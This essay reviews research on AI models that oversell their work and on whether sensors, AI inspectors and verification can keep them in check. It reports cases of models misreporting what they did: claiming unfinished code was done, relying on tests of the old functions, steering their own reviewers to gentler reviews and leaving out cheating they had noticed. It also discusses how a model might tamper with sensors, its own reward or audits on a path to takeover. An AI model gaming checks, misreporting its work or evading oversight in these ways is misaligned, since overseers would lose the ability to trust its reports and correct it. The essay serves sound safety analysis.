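Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had already described a more ordinary kind of misleading work in April 2026. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research, is mostly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and often claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. This was worst on large, difficult tasks and on tasks where neither a program nor an expert taking a quick look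 can judge the results.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it partway through a job. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model presented keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

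Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but not reliably. Greenblatt found that models' write-ups sometimes persuaded reviewers that a failed project had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Reviewers without this warning missed much more. When the model doing the work launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a gentler review.

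Sometimes the reviewing model recognized the cheating but didn't report it until asked. Greenblatt had several copies of a model work on a task with a numerical score, then had another model compare their approaches and merge them. One approach got its high score by blatant cheating. The merging model's summary didn't mention this, and Greenblatt wasted time tuning the mixture. When he asked, the model immediately identified the cheating.

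Running more attempts can make this worse. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a convincing cheat, which a reviewer will always prefer to honest work. If the reviewer picks the best of ten attempts, the chance of ending up with a cheat rises from 10% to 65%. Greenblatt thought he saw more cheating when he picked the best of several runs, though he wasn't sure how much of this came from the tasks being larger.

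He eventually built a system of checklists, planners and reviewers that solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. The system slowed the work down. It also depended on his judgment of what was going wrong, so it wouldn't help much with research he couldn't judge himself.

Greenblatt doubts that the models had a hidden plan. He calls their tendency apparent-success-seeking, and suspects that it is mostly a collection of habits that earned reward in training because graders couldn't check the work well. This is similar to reward-seeking, but a model with such habits need not think about reward. He says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. But he also describes a model that could stop only after printing a statement that it had completed the whole checklist. It sometimes printed the statement when it wasn't true, which he calls clearly a lie.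 People often can't tell a lie from a bad habit by looking only at a model's output.

If these trends continue, Greenblatt expects a regime he calls "Slopolis", in which even highly capable AI systems do sloppy but good-looking work in areas where results are hard to check or experts disagree. The systems might not know that the work is bad. At the beginning of 2025, he thought "Hackistan" was more likely, a regime in which AI systems cheat flagrantly and people can often detect it afterwards. He thinks people could notice that they were in Slopolis, but that AI companies are biased against noticing.

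Slopolis can happen without a plot like Agent-4's. It is dangerous because companies plan to have AI do most of their safety research, then let it decide how to manage the risks from its successors. It is also hard to check whether a model is ready for that responsibility. A company might rely on the model's own research to find out, and in Slopolis that research could look excellent even if the model weren't ready.

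### Why safety research suffers more

Alex Mallen, also writing for Redwood Research, uses the term "Potemkin work" for output that looks good but lacks substance. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes it as one of four ways that "fitness-seekers", Mallen's term for systems that try to perform well in training and tests, could lead to disaster. Some fitness-seekers seek reward, while others might seek continued use by developers. All of them try to do well only in ways that someone might check.

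Research that only looks good harms safety work more than work on making AI more capable. Suppose a company's AI systems propose 100 ways to make a model more capable and 100 ways to make it safer, and 20 of each work. The company can test the capability ideas on good benchmarks and keep roughly the right 20. If all the safety ideas look equally good to reviewers, four in five of those the company adopts will be useless. AI labour of the same quality would then speed up the company's progress toward powerful systems and give it false confidence that it can control them.

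Mallen's contrast between safety and capability research is a matter of degree. Some safety questions have clear tests, such as whether a monitor catches a planted attack, and some capability research depends on taste that no benchmark measures. The argument is most convincing for questions like whether a model would seize power if it could, because nobody can safely run the decisive test.

Mallen says AI that is too careless to speed up development might give people more time if they mean to slow AI down and do the necessary safety research themselves. But if the plan is to have AI do the safety research, as Mallen says it is at several leading companies, work that only looks good could ruin the plan.

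Bad research can also have innocent causes. A model may have had too little useful feedback to learn to do well, or it may not be trying. Mallen thinks that fitness-seekers would at least respond quickly to better incentives. They already aim to score well, so developers might redirect them with a small amount of carefully graded training, or by telling them truthfully what the new grader rewards. This could improve work that skilled people can assess given enough time. It would help less with questions on which the best available graders disagree.

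### From looking successful to taking control

Bad safety research can lead to disaster even if no researcher, human or AI, wants power. A company can build a dangerous successor because its safety assessments were wrong. Greenblatt and Mallen also describe a more direct route, in which the AI that wants to look successful itself takes over. They trace this route to Cotra's story about Alex and Christiano's 2021 story about sensors.

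This could start with an effort to fix sloppy work. Suppose a company grades a model's reports on the day they're submitted, so serious errors only have to go unnoticed for a day. The company then starts lowering the grade if anyone finds a serious error within a month. The model can now do well by making fewer errors or by hiding them for a month. If the company extends the period to several years, hiding an error may require influence over colleagues, records and later audits. Karnofsky's systems change in a similar way, from working for feedback at the end of the day to planning how to avoid penalties far in the future.

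The main concern in an appendix to Greenblatt's essay, written mostly by Mallen, is that companies will train models on their real work. Companies have a good commercial reason to do this, since it could fix many of the faults customers notice. But it would also teach models which faults nobody notices. A model might even maintain the code that trains it, which would give it a chance to tamper with its own reward.

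A fitness-seeker may want very little, though, and people could give it a high score very easily. If people give a system what it wants 99% of the time, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, takeover is the better choice only if it would succeed more than 99% of the time. Mallen therefore expects this danger mainly from extremely capable systems. Such a system might also doubt that people would keep treating it well during a chaotic period when they were building its replacement.

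Copies of a fitness-seeker don't necessarily share a goal. One that wants a high score on its present task would report another's misconduct if that raised its score. Mallen is somewhat sceptical that such a narrow aim would lead directly to world takeover, and that systems capable of takeover would still be fitness-seekers. Some fitness-seekers might develop more ambitious aims while working and spread them to other copies through shared notes or memory. Mallen says at the outset that this is speculation. Mallen thinks sloppy safety and strategy work is plausibly the main way fitness-seekers could cause people to lose control, and Greenblatt's observations are most relevant to that risk.

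### Whether the work has improved

Greenblatt's evidence is detailed but comes mostly from his own experience. He often ran models unsupervised for long periods on unusually difficult tasks, which he says probably made the problems more common and more visible. He heard similar complaints from others, though some people told him that OpenAI's coding models oversold their work less. He couldn't always tell whether a model was misleading him or just wasn't capable enough.

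He also gave about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost entirely gone. Both forecasts were for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree and judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing one.

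His year runs until April 2027, and the models have changed a lot since he wrote. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for anyone who plans to use them as reviewers.

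*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round, held in October. It defines a score as the share of Epoch's requirements that the work meets, so 100% would mean a model could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, both at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model scored 17 points higher in the later one, and OpenAI's best model didn't improve.

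One result from October resembles the research in these stories. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This may have been an honest mistake, but it would have misled readers who trusted the report about the models' abilities.

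In another test, Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent human paper that they hadn't seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Overselling could do little harm here, because Epoch could check any claim against measured performance.

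These tests are only indirect evidence about Greenblatt's forecast, because they mainly measure the quality of the work. A model can describe its work accurately even if the work falls short of Epoch's standard, and a better model can exaggerate more subtly. After trying Fable 5.2, the blogger Ethan Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. Moving past simple errors is clear progress, but it may also make the remaining faults harder for readers to spot.

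AI companies report improvements in honesty too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the company's best aligned and praises its transparent communication. Greenblatt had been sceptical of similar statements from Anthropic, because its favourable descriptions of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 didn't match his experience. He also argued that companies mostly improve results on the alignment measures they have, while misbehaviour tends to appear on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. A fixed set of tests gets easier as models improve, so newer models can score better even if they mislead people just as often on tasks at the limit of their ability.

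### Whether commercial pressure will fix it

Customers who pay for a finished program don't want one that only looks finished, and AI companies lose time when their own models produce bad research. The companies therefore have strong reasons to fix overselling before they can automate their own work. Greenblatt accepts much of this argument. He expects the faults that are easiest to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly, and says companies will have to solve many of them to fully automate AI research.

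Greenblatt doubts whether the improvement would reach safety research. Companies might collect better training data for capability tasks, or build systems that excel at raising easily measured scores, but neither would help much with questions that have no clear score. Methods that help people supervise somewhat harder work would improve some safety research, but not enough to justify handing all of it to AI. The most hopeful possibility is that companies find general ways to make good habits carry over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. He thinks this would probably solve most of the problem, provided the models aren't deliberately deceiving people.

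Epoch's experience fits the distinction. It dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Anyone on the staff can see whether a chart is acceptable. The leading models still did worse on open-ended tasks that required judgment, although those tasks are also valuable to Epoch and other customers.

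Commercial pressure can apply to some of those tasks, because a customer may discover months later that the advice was bad and change supplier. The pressure is much weaker if the customer never finds out, or finds out only after a disaster. Greenblatt would like companies to develop tests for research that is very hard to check, and to train their models to do well on them. He expects these tests to be difficult to build, because someone first has to work out what good research on those questions looks like.

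## Arguments over whether independent checks can keep up

Customers can't punish bad work they never find out about, so somebody has to check the work independently. Most of the stories so far turn bad when the last independent check fails, but there are four reasons to hope that checks could keep up with AI. People could install more sensors, build sensors that are very hard to corrupt, or use AI inspectors to catch other AI systems. Checking work may also be easier than doing it.

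### How many cameras are enough

Suppose a plan to steal the diamond has to falsify 100 cameras, with a 10% chance of success on each. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of falsifying them all is

0.1^100 = 10^−100,

which is zero for any practical purpose. Now suppose one supplier wrote the software for all 100 cameras, and there is a 1% chance that the AI can compromise that supplier. A single break-in would falsify every camera, so the chance of total failure is about 1%.

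Buying 900 more cameras from the same supplier, for a total of 1,000, would leave the chance that they all fail together at about 1%. Three cameras from three unrelated suppliers would do better. Each has about an 11% chance of failing, counting failures of both the supplier and the camera itself, so all three would fail together about 0.13% of the time.

Counting cameras is easier than confirming that their suppliers are unrelated. Different suppliers may buy the same chip, send their pictures over the same network or store them in the same data centre. In Christiano's 2021 story, machines build all of these. The theorem about corrupted rewards guarantees that people can learn the truth only if they can limit how many reports are corrupt, and a shared weakness removes that limit.

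People could also test the cameras, for example by moving the diamond and watching whether the picture changes. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives two reasons why such an experiment might reveal nothing. The AI may also have corrupted the sensors that record the result, beyond people's ability to repair them. Or it may have corrupted the equipment that carries out the experiment, so that people see something different from what happened. People might get around this by running experiments through the sensors and equipment that the AI uses for its own work, since corrupting those would interfere with its plans. That would help only if the AI had no clean copy of the data.

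### Making tampering harder than the job

ARC also considers hardening sensors until corrupting them is more difficult than doing the job honestly. People would install many overlapping sensors, study how each might fail, and pay teams to attack them. Christiano, who wrote the proposal, found it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion succeeding today without leaving a trace.

The harder the job, the harder the sensors must be to corrupt. In the invented city, cutting emissions takes 100 units of effort and altering the monitors takes 1. If altering them took 150, honest work would be easier than tampering. But if the council later wanted a reduction that took 1,000, it would have to harden the monitors again. An AI could also corrupt the monitors once, with 150 units of effort, and use them to fake ten reductions that would take 100 each. Corrupting the monitors must therefore take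 more effort than all the work they will measure before someone discovers the corruption.

ARC gives several reasons for hope. People would only have to decide whether a particular record might be the result of tampering, so they wouldn't need a sensor that reliably detected a rebellion. They could reject any plan that left something odd in the record without good reason. Other AI systems could help them design and defend the sensors. Many of the frightening plans also involve building another agent to do the tampering, and supervisors could watch for that step.

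One of its two worries is that a system may learn to treat whatever ends up in a file in a data centre as the sensor reading. Making cameras harder to corrupt would then not be enough, because anyone who seized the data centre could rewrite the file. The other worry is that the most capable systems would in some sense all want to tamper, and only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them. A mistaken assumption or a sudden shock could then be enough for the defence to fail.

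A reader suggested using cryptography to protect the diamond. A tiny tag inside the stone would hold a secret code and could prove this without revealing the code. A laser would keep challenging the tag, and a high-speed camera would record the tag's replies. To fake the footage, a thief would have to extract the code or reroute the signals between one frame and the next, which is a thousandth of a second at 1,000 frames a second.

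Christiano thought such methods could plausibly protect sensors even against attackers far more intelligent than people, especially if the hardware destroyed its secret when it detected trouble, though it would still need sensors to do so. He thought the weakest point was attaching the tag, since its replies show only where the tag is and people need another way to know that the tag is inside the diamond. He doubted that the idea would matter much in practice and said that, in the worst case, hardening was "still not something you can rely on". Neither he nor the reader wanted alignment to depend on hardening, and he agreed that it would be very bad to build AI systems that would prefer to tamper and were held back only by physical constraints.

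The reader wasn't sure the method would work for anything much more complicated than a diamond. A diamond is a single object that can carry a tag, unlike the safety of a city or the soundness of a research result.

### Why no inspector exposes the plot

A reader asked why no rival inspector in Christiano's 2021 story earns a reward by exposing the final plot. Christiano replied that people couldn't see the plot was bad even with every catch pointed out. If an inspector could explain it, people would hardly need AI systems to compete, because they would already be training some systems to explain risks to them. The plot might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on interactions between computer systems that no person can follow. An experiment might settle the matter but be far too expensive for people who lack the AI systems' intuition about where to look.

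On this account, offering inspectors a larger reward wouldn't help, because people couldn't tell which warnings deserved it. Suppose an inspector gains 1 point when people accept a warning and loses 1 when they reject it. If people accept 90% of true warnings and 10% of false ones, a true warning earns 0.8 points on average and a false one loses 0.8, so the inspector does best by giving only true warnings. If they accept 55% of true warnings and 52% of false ones, both kinds earn points on average, so the inspector does best by warning about everything. Raising the penalty for a rejected warning to 1.15 points would make only true warnings worthwhile. But at 1.05 false warnings would still earn points, and at 1.25 even true ones would lose them, so people would have to know their own error rates very precisely to set the right penalty.

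Christiano conceded that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view. The story also assumes that the change takes several years, that society is reasonably competent, and that AI systems keep pursuing what their training rewarded. He said these assumptions might rule out the most plausible failures. He still expected events to become incomprehensible eventually, but thought AI systems would more likely have time to solve alignment first, or help people reach a safer political order.

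The reader's objection is strongest early on, when plots still contain things people recognise. An inspector that finds a weapon in a widget factory can show people the weapon. Christiano's answer depends on a later period when nothing in the factory looks like a weapon, and he does not estimate how long people would have before then.

### Inspectors with the same blind spots

An inspector doesn't have to join a plot to miss it. Two honest inspectors may overlook the same problem, and people may then mistake their agreement for confirmation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim as

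p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each inspector accepts a false claim and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the two chances are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both inspectors fail together 0.5% of the time. If the first inspector makes every mistake that the second one makes, the figure is 5%, ten times as high. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2.5%.

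There is evidence that AI models make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most strongly correlated among accurate models and among models that shared a developer or underlying design. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

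*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of a high correlation may come from events that nobody could have predicted, so the 0.77 figure is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it looks. For example, if two forecasters independently give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 points.

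Using inspectors from different developers did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea on 15 openly available models. They used simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both classified a false claim as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%).

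The formula shows why the benefit is small. With error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving both error rates, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces joint failures to about 1.3%. Models from different families are also much less independent than cameras from unrelated suppliers, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

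People can catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, both are wrong about the false one. But if they accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look like correct answers. Training a model to be more consistent can therefore hide its mistakes from this test.

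These experiments used claims with known answers, and nobody was trying to fool the models. A deliberate deceiver can cause reviewers to make the same mistake. Greenblatt found that convincing write-ups sometimes persuaded AI reviewers that failed projects had succeeded, and ten reviewers who read the same write-up may all be misled.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) suggests that unreliable AI is acceptable where answers are far easier to check than to find. It gives the example of finding the two 1,000-digit prime numbers that were multiplied to make a given product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but anyone who has them can confirm the answer by multiplying them, which a computer can do almost instantly.

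Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, seemed to Christiano to be arguing that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. In a later discussion, he said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and that testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one.

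John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general rule that checking a solution is easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He points out that people often draw this intuition from the class of problems computer scientists call NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

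Christiano replied that people don't have to accept every possible program. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller one instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, he can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. This is a good answer when clear examples exist and the producer will supply them.

Wentworth's stronger argument is about producers who want to deceive, and so look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that handing work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.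 That chance is enough if penalties can deter the fraud, as they do early in his 2021 story, but not if a single successful fraud would remove people's power to impose penalties.

They also disagreed about software security. Certifying a program as secure is very hard because a defender has to protect all of it, and an attacker can hide a single weakness anywhere. Christiano pointed out that a weakness is usually easy to confirm once someone has identified it. If people can't follow the explanation, whoever found the weakness can demonstrate it by attacking the program.

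This also partly answers his own story, in which machines leave security holes in the world's sensors. An inspector that couldn't explain the whole plot could still falsify one camera's output in front of witnesses. People would then know that the hole existed, though not who had put it there or how many others remained.

Another commenter asked how finding and fixing flaws could show that none were left. Suppose a plan has ten flaws. In each round, AI inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each of the first nine, but they all share a blind spot for the tenth. After three rounds of repairs, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the nine remain. The inspectors will almost certainly report that the plan is sound, even though it still contains the tenth flaw. Inspectors can prove that a flaw exists by pointing to it, but there may be no short proof that a plan conceals nothing harmful.

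Wentworth thought people would rarely notice flaws that are too hard to confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found the tricks fairly easy for non-experts to recognise once pointed out. That supports his view for tricks written by people, but tricks devised by a more capable AI could be harder to confirm.

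### Easier is not always easy enough

Wentworth returned to the dispute in 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He argued that most things in his house, from the fridge to the water bottle, were probably bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't know to look for. He expected the same problem with research delegated to AI, because people don't fully understand what they want or what to pay attention to.

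One commenter replied that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim, because finding every fault in a fridge may be hard for a buyer but is still much easier than building a better fridge. This is a fair defence of what Christiano wrote, but it doesn't show that people can check enough. If a safety plan takes 10,000 hours to produce and 1,000 hours to check, checking is ten times easier, but a team that must decide within 100 hours still can't finish the check.

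Wentworth added that a single property can make delegation unsafe if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. His examples include whether a system is deceiving people strategically and whether it is building another AI. Another commenter answered that people could learn from the simpler kinds of deception they catch. If a training method often produced those, people could stop using it or change it before relying on the more capable models it produces. The remaining danger is that the method teaches models to avoid only the kinds of deception that people catch, as happens in Cotra's story.

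### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics is the best case for Christiano's view, but even mathematicians can accept a flawed proof for years. In the nineteenth century, they took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In 2026, AI models solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and a program called Lean checked the proofs. The check doesn't depend on whether the models aimed to help mathematicians or only to get a high score. Lean rejects a false step however persuasive the explanation around it is. People have to trust Lean and read the theorem's statement to make sure it matches what they meant, but they don't have to understand how the model found the proof, or even every step of it.

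A policy or a safety plan has no such statement to check. A commenter suggested asking AI for proofs that its alignment work was sound. Wentworth gave an example that shows a difficulty with this elsewhere in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he was arguing that most real-world problems aren't in NP. He imagined an AI that hands him a proof that a certain fridge best fits his long-term values. A computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. But Wentworth doesn't understand his own values well enough to know whether the assumptions describe them correctly, so the proof wouldn't tell him which fridge to buy.

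A proof that an AI system is safe would also need assumptions about the world, such as how the system will behave in untested situations and whether its sensors are accurate. If the same system supplies the evidence for those assumptions, a computer could check every step of the argument and still accept a false conclusion. A proof could still establish something narrower, such as that a program never writes to a certain file. That would help protect a record, but it wouldn't show that the record was true.

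Christiano thinks alignment research is harder to check than mathematics. In a 2022 exchange with Wentworth, he placed it between fields where good work is much easier to recognise than to produce and fields that depend on complicated judgments. Wentworth replied that checking is easy where researchers have exact definitions of what they are studying, and that alignment doesn't yet have them. Christiano thought people could recognise good definitions more easily than invent them. If he is right, AI might propose definitions as well as proofs, though people would still have to judge whether a definition of deception, for example, covers the cases that matter.

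People usually discover bad judgments of this kind when something fails. But Christiano also wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so practical failures won't force them to solve it until too late. He expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments, but thought they would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions. Other research fields' records are therefore only partly reassuring, because much of their checking happened when people used the results.

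The commenter who defended Christiano's claim about fridges also thought the dispute mattered less than it seemed. Suppose AI progress will continue whatever people do, and people have systems twice as capable as themselves. If those systems are misaligned, human research alone probably won't be enough to align the next ones, so people lose little by delegating it. If the systems are aligned, their help improves the odds. The argument assumes that people can't slow progress. If they can, unsound safety research may do harm by persuading them that they don't need to slow down.
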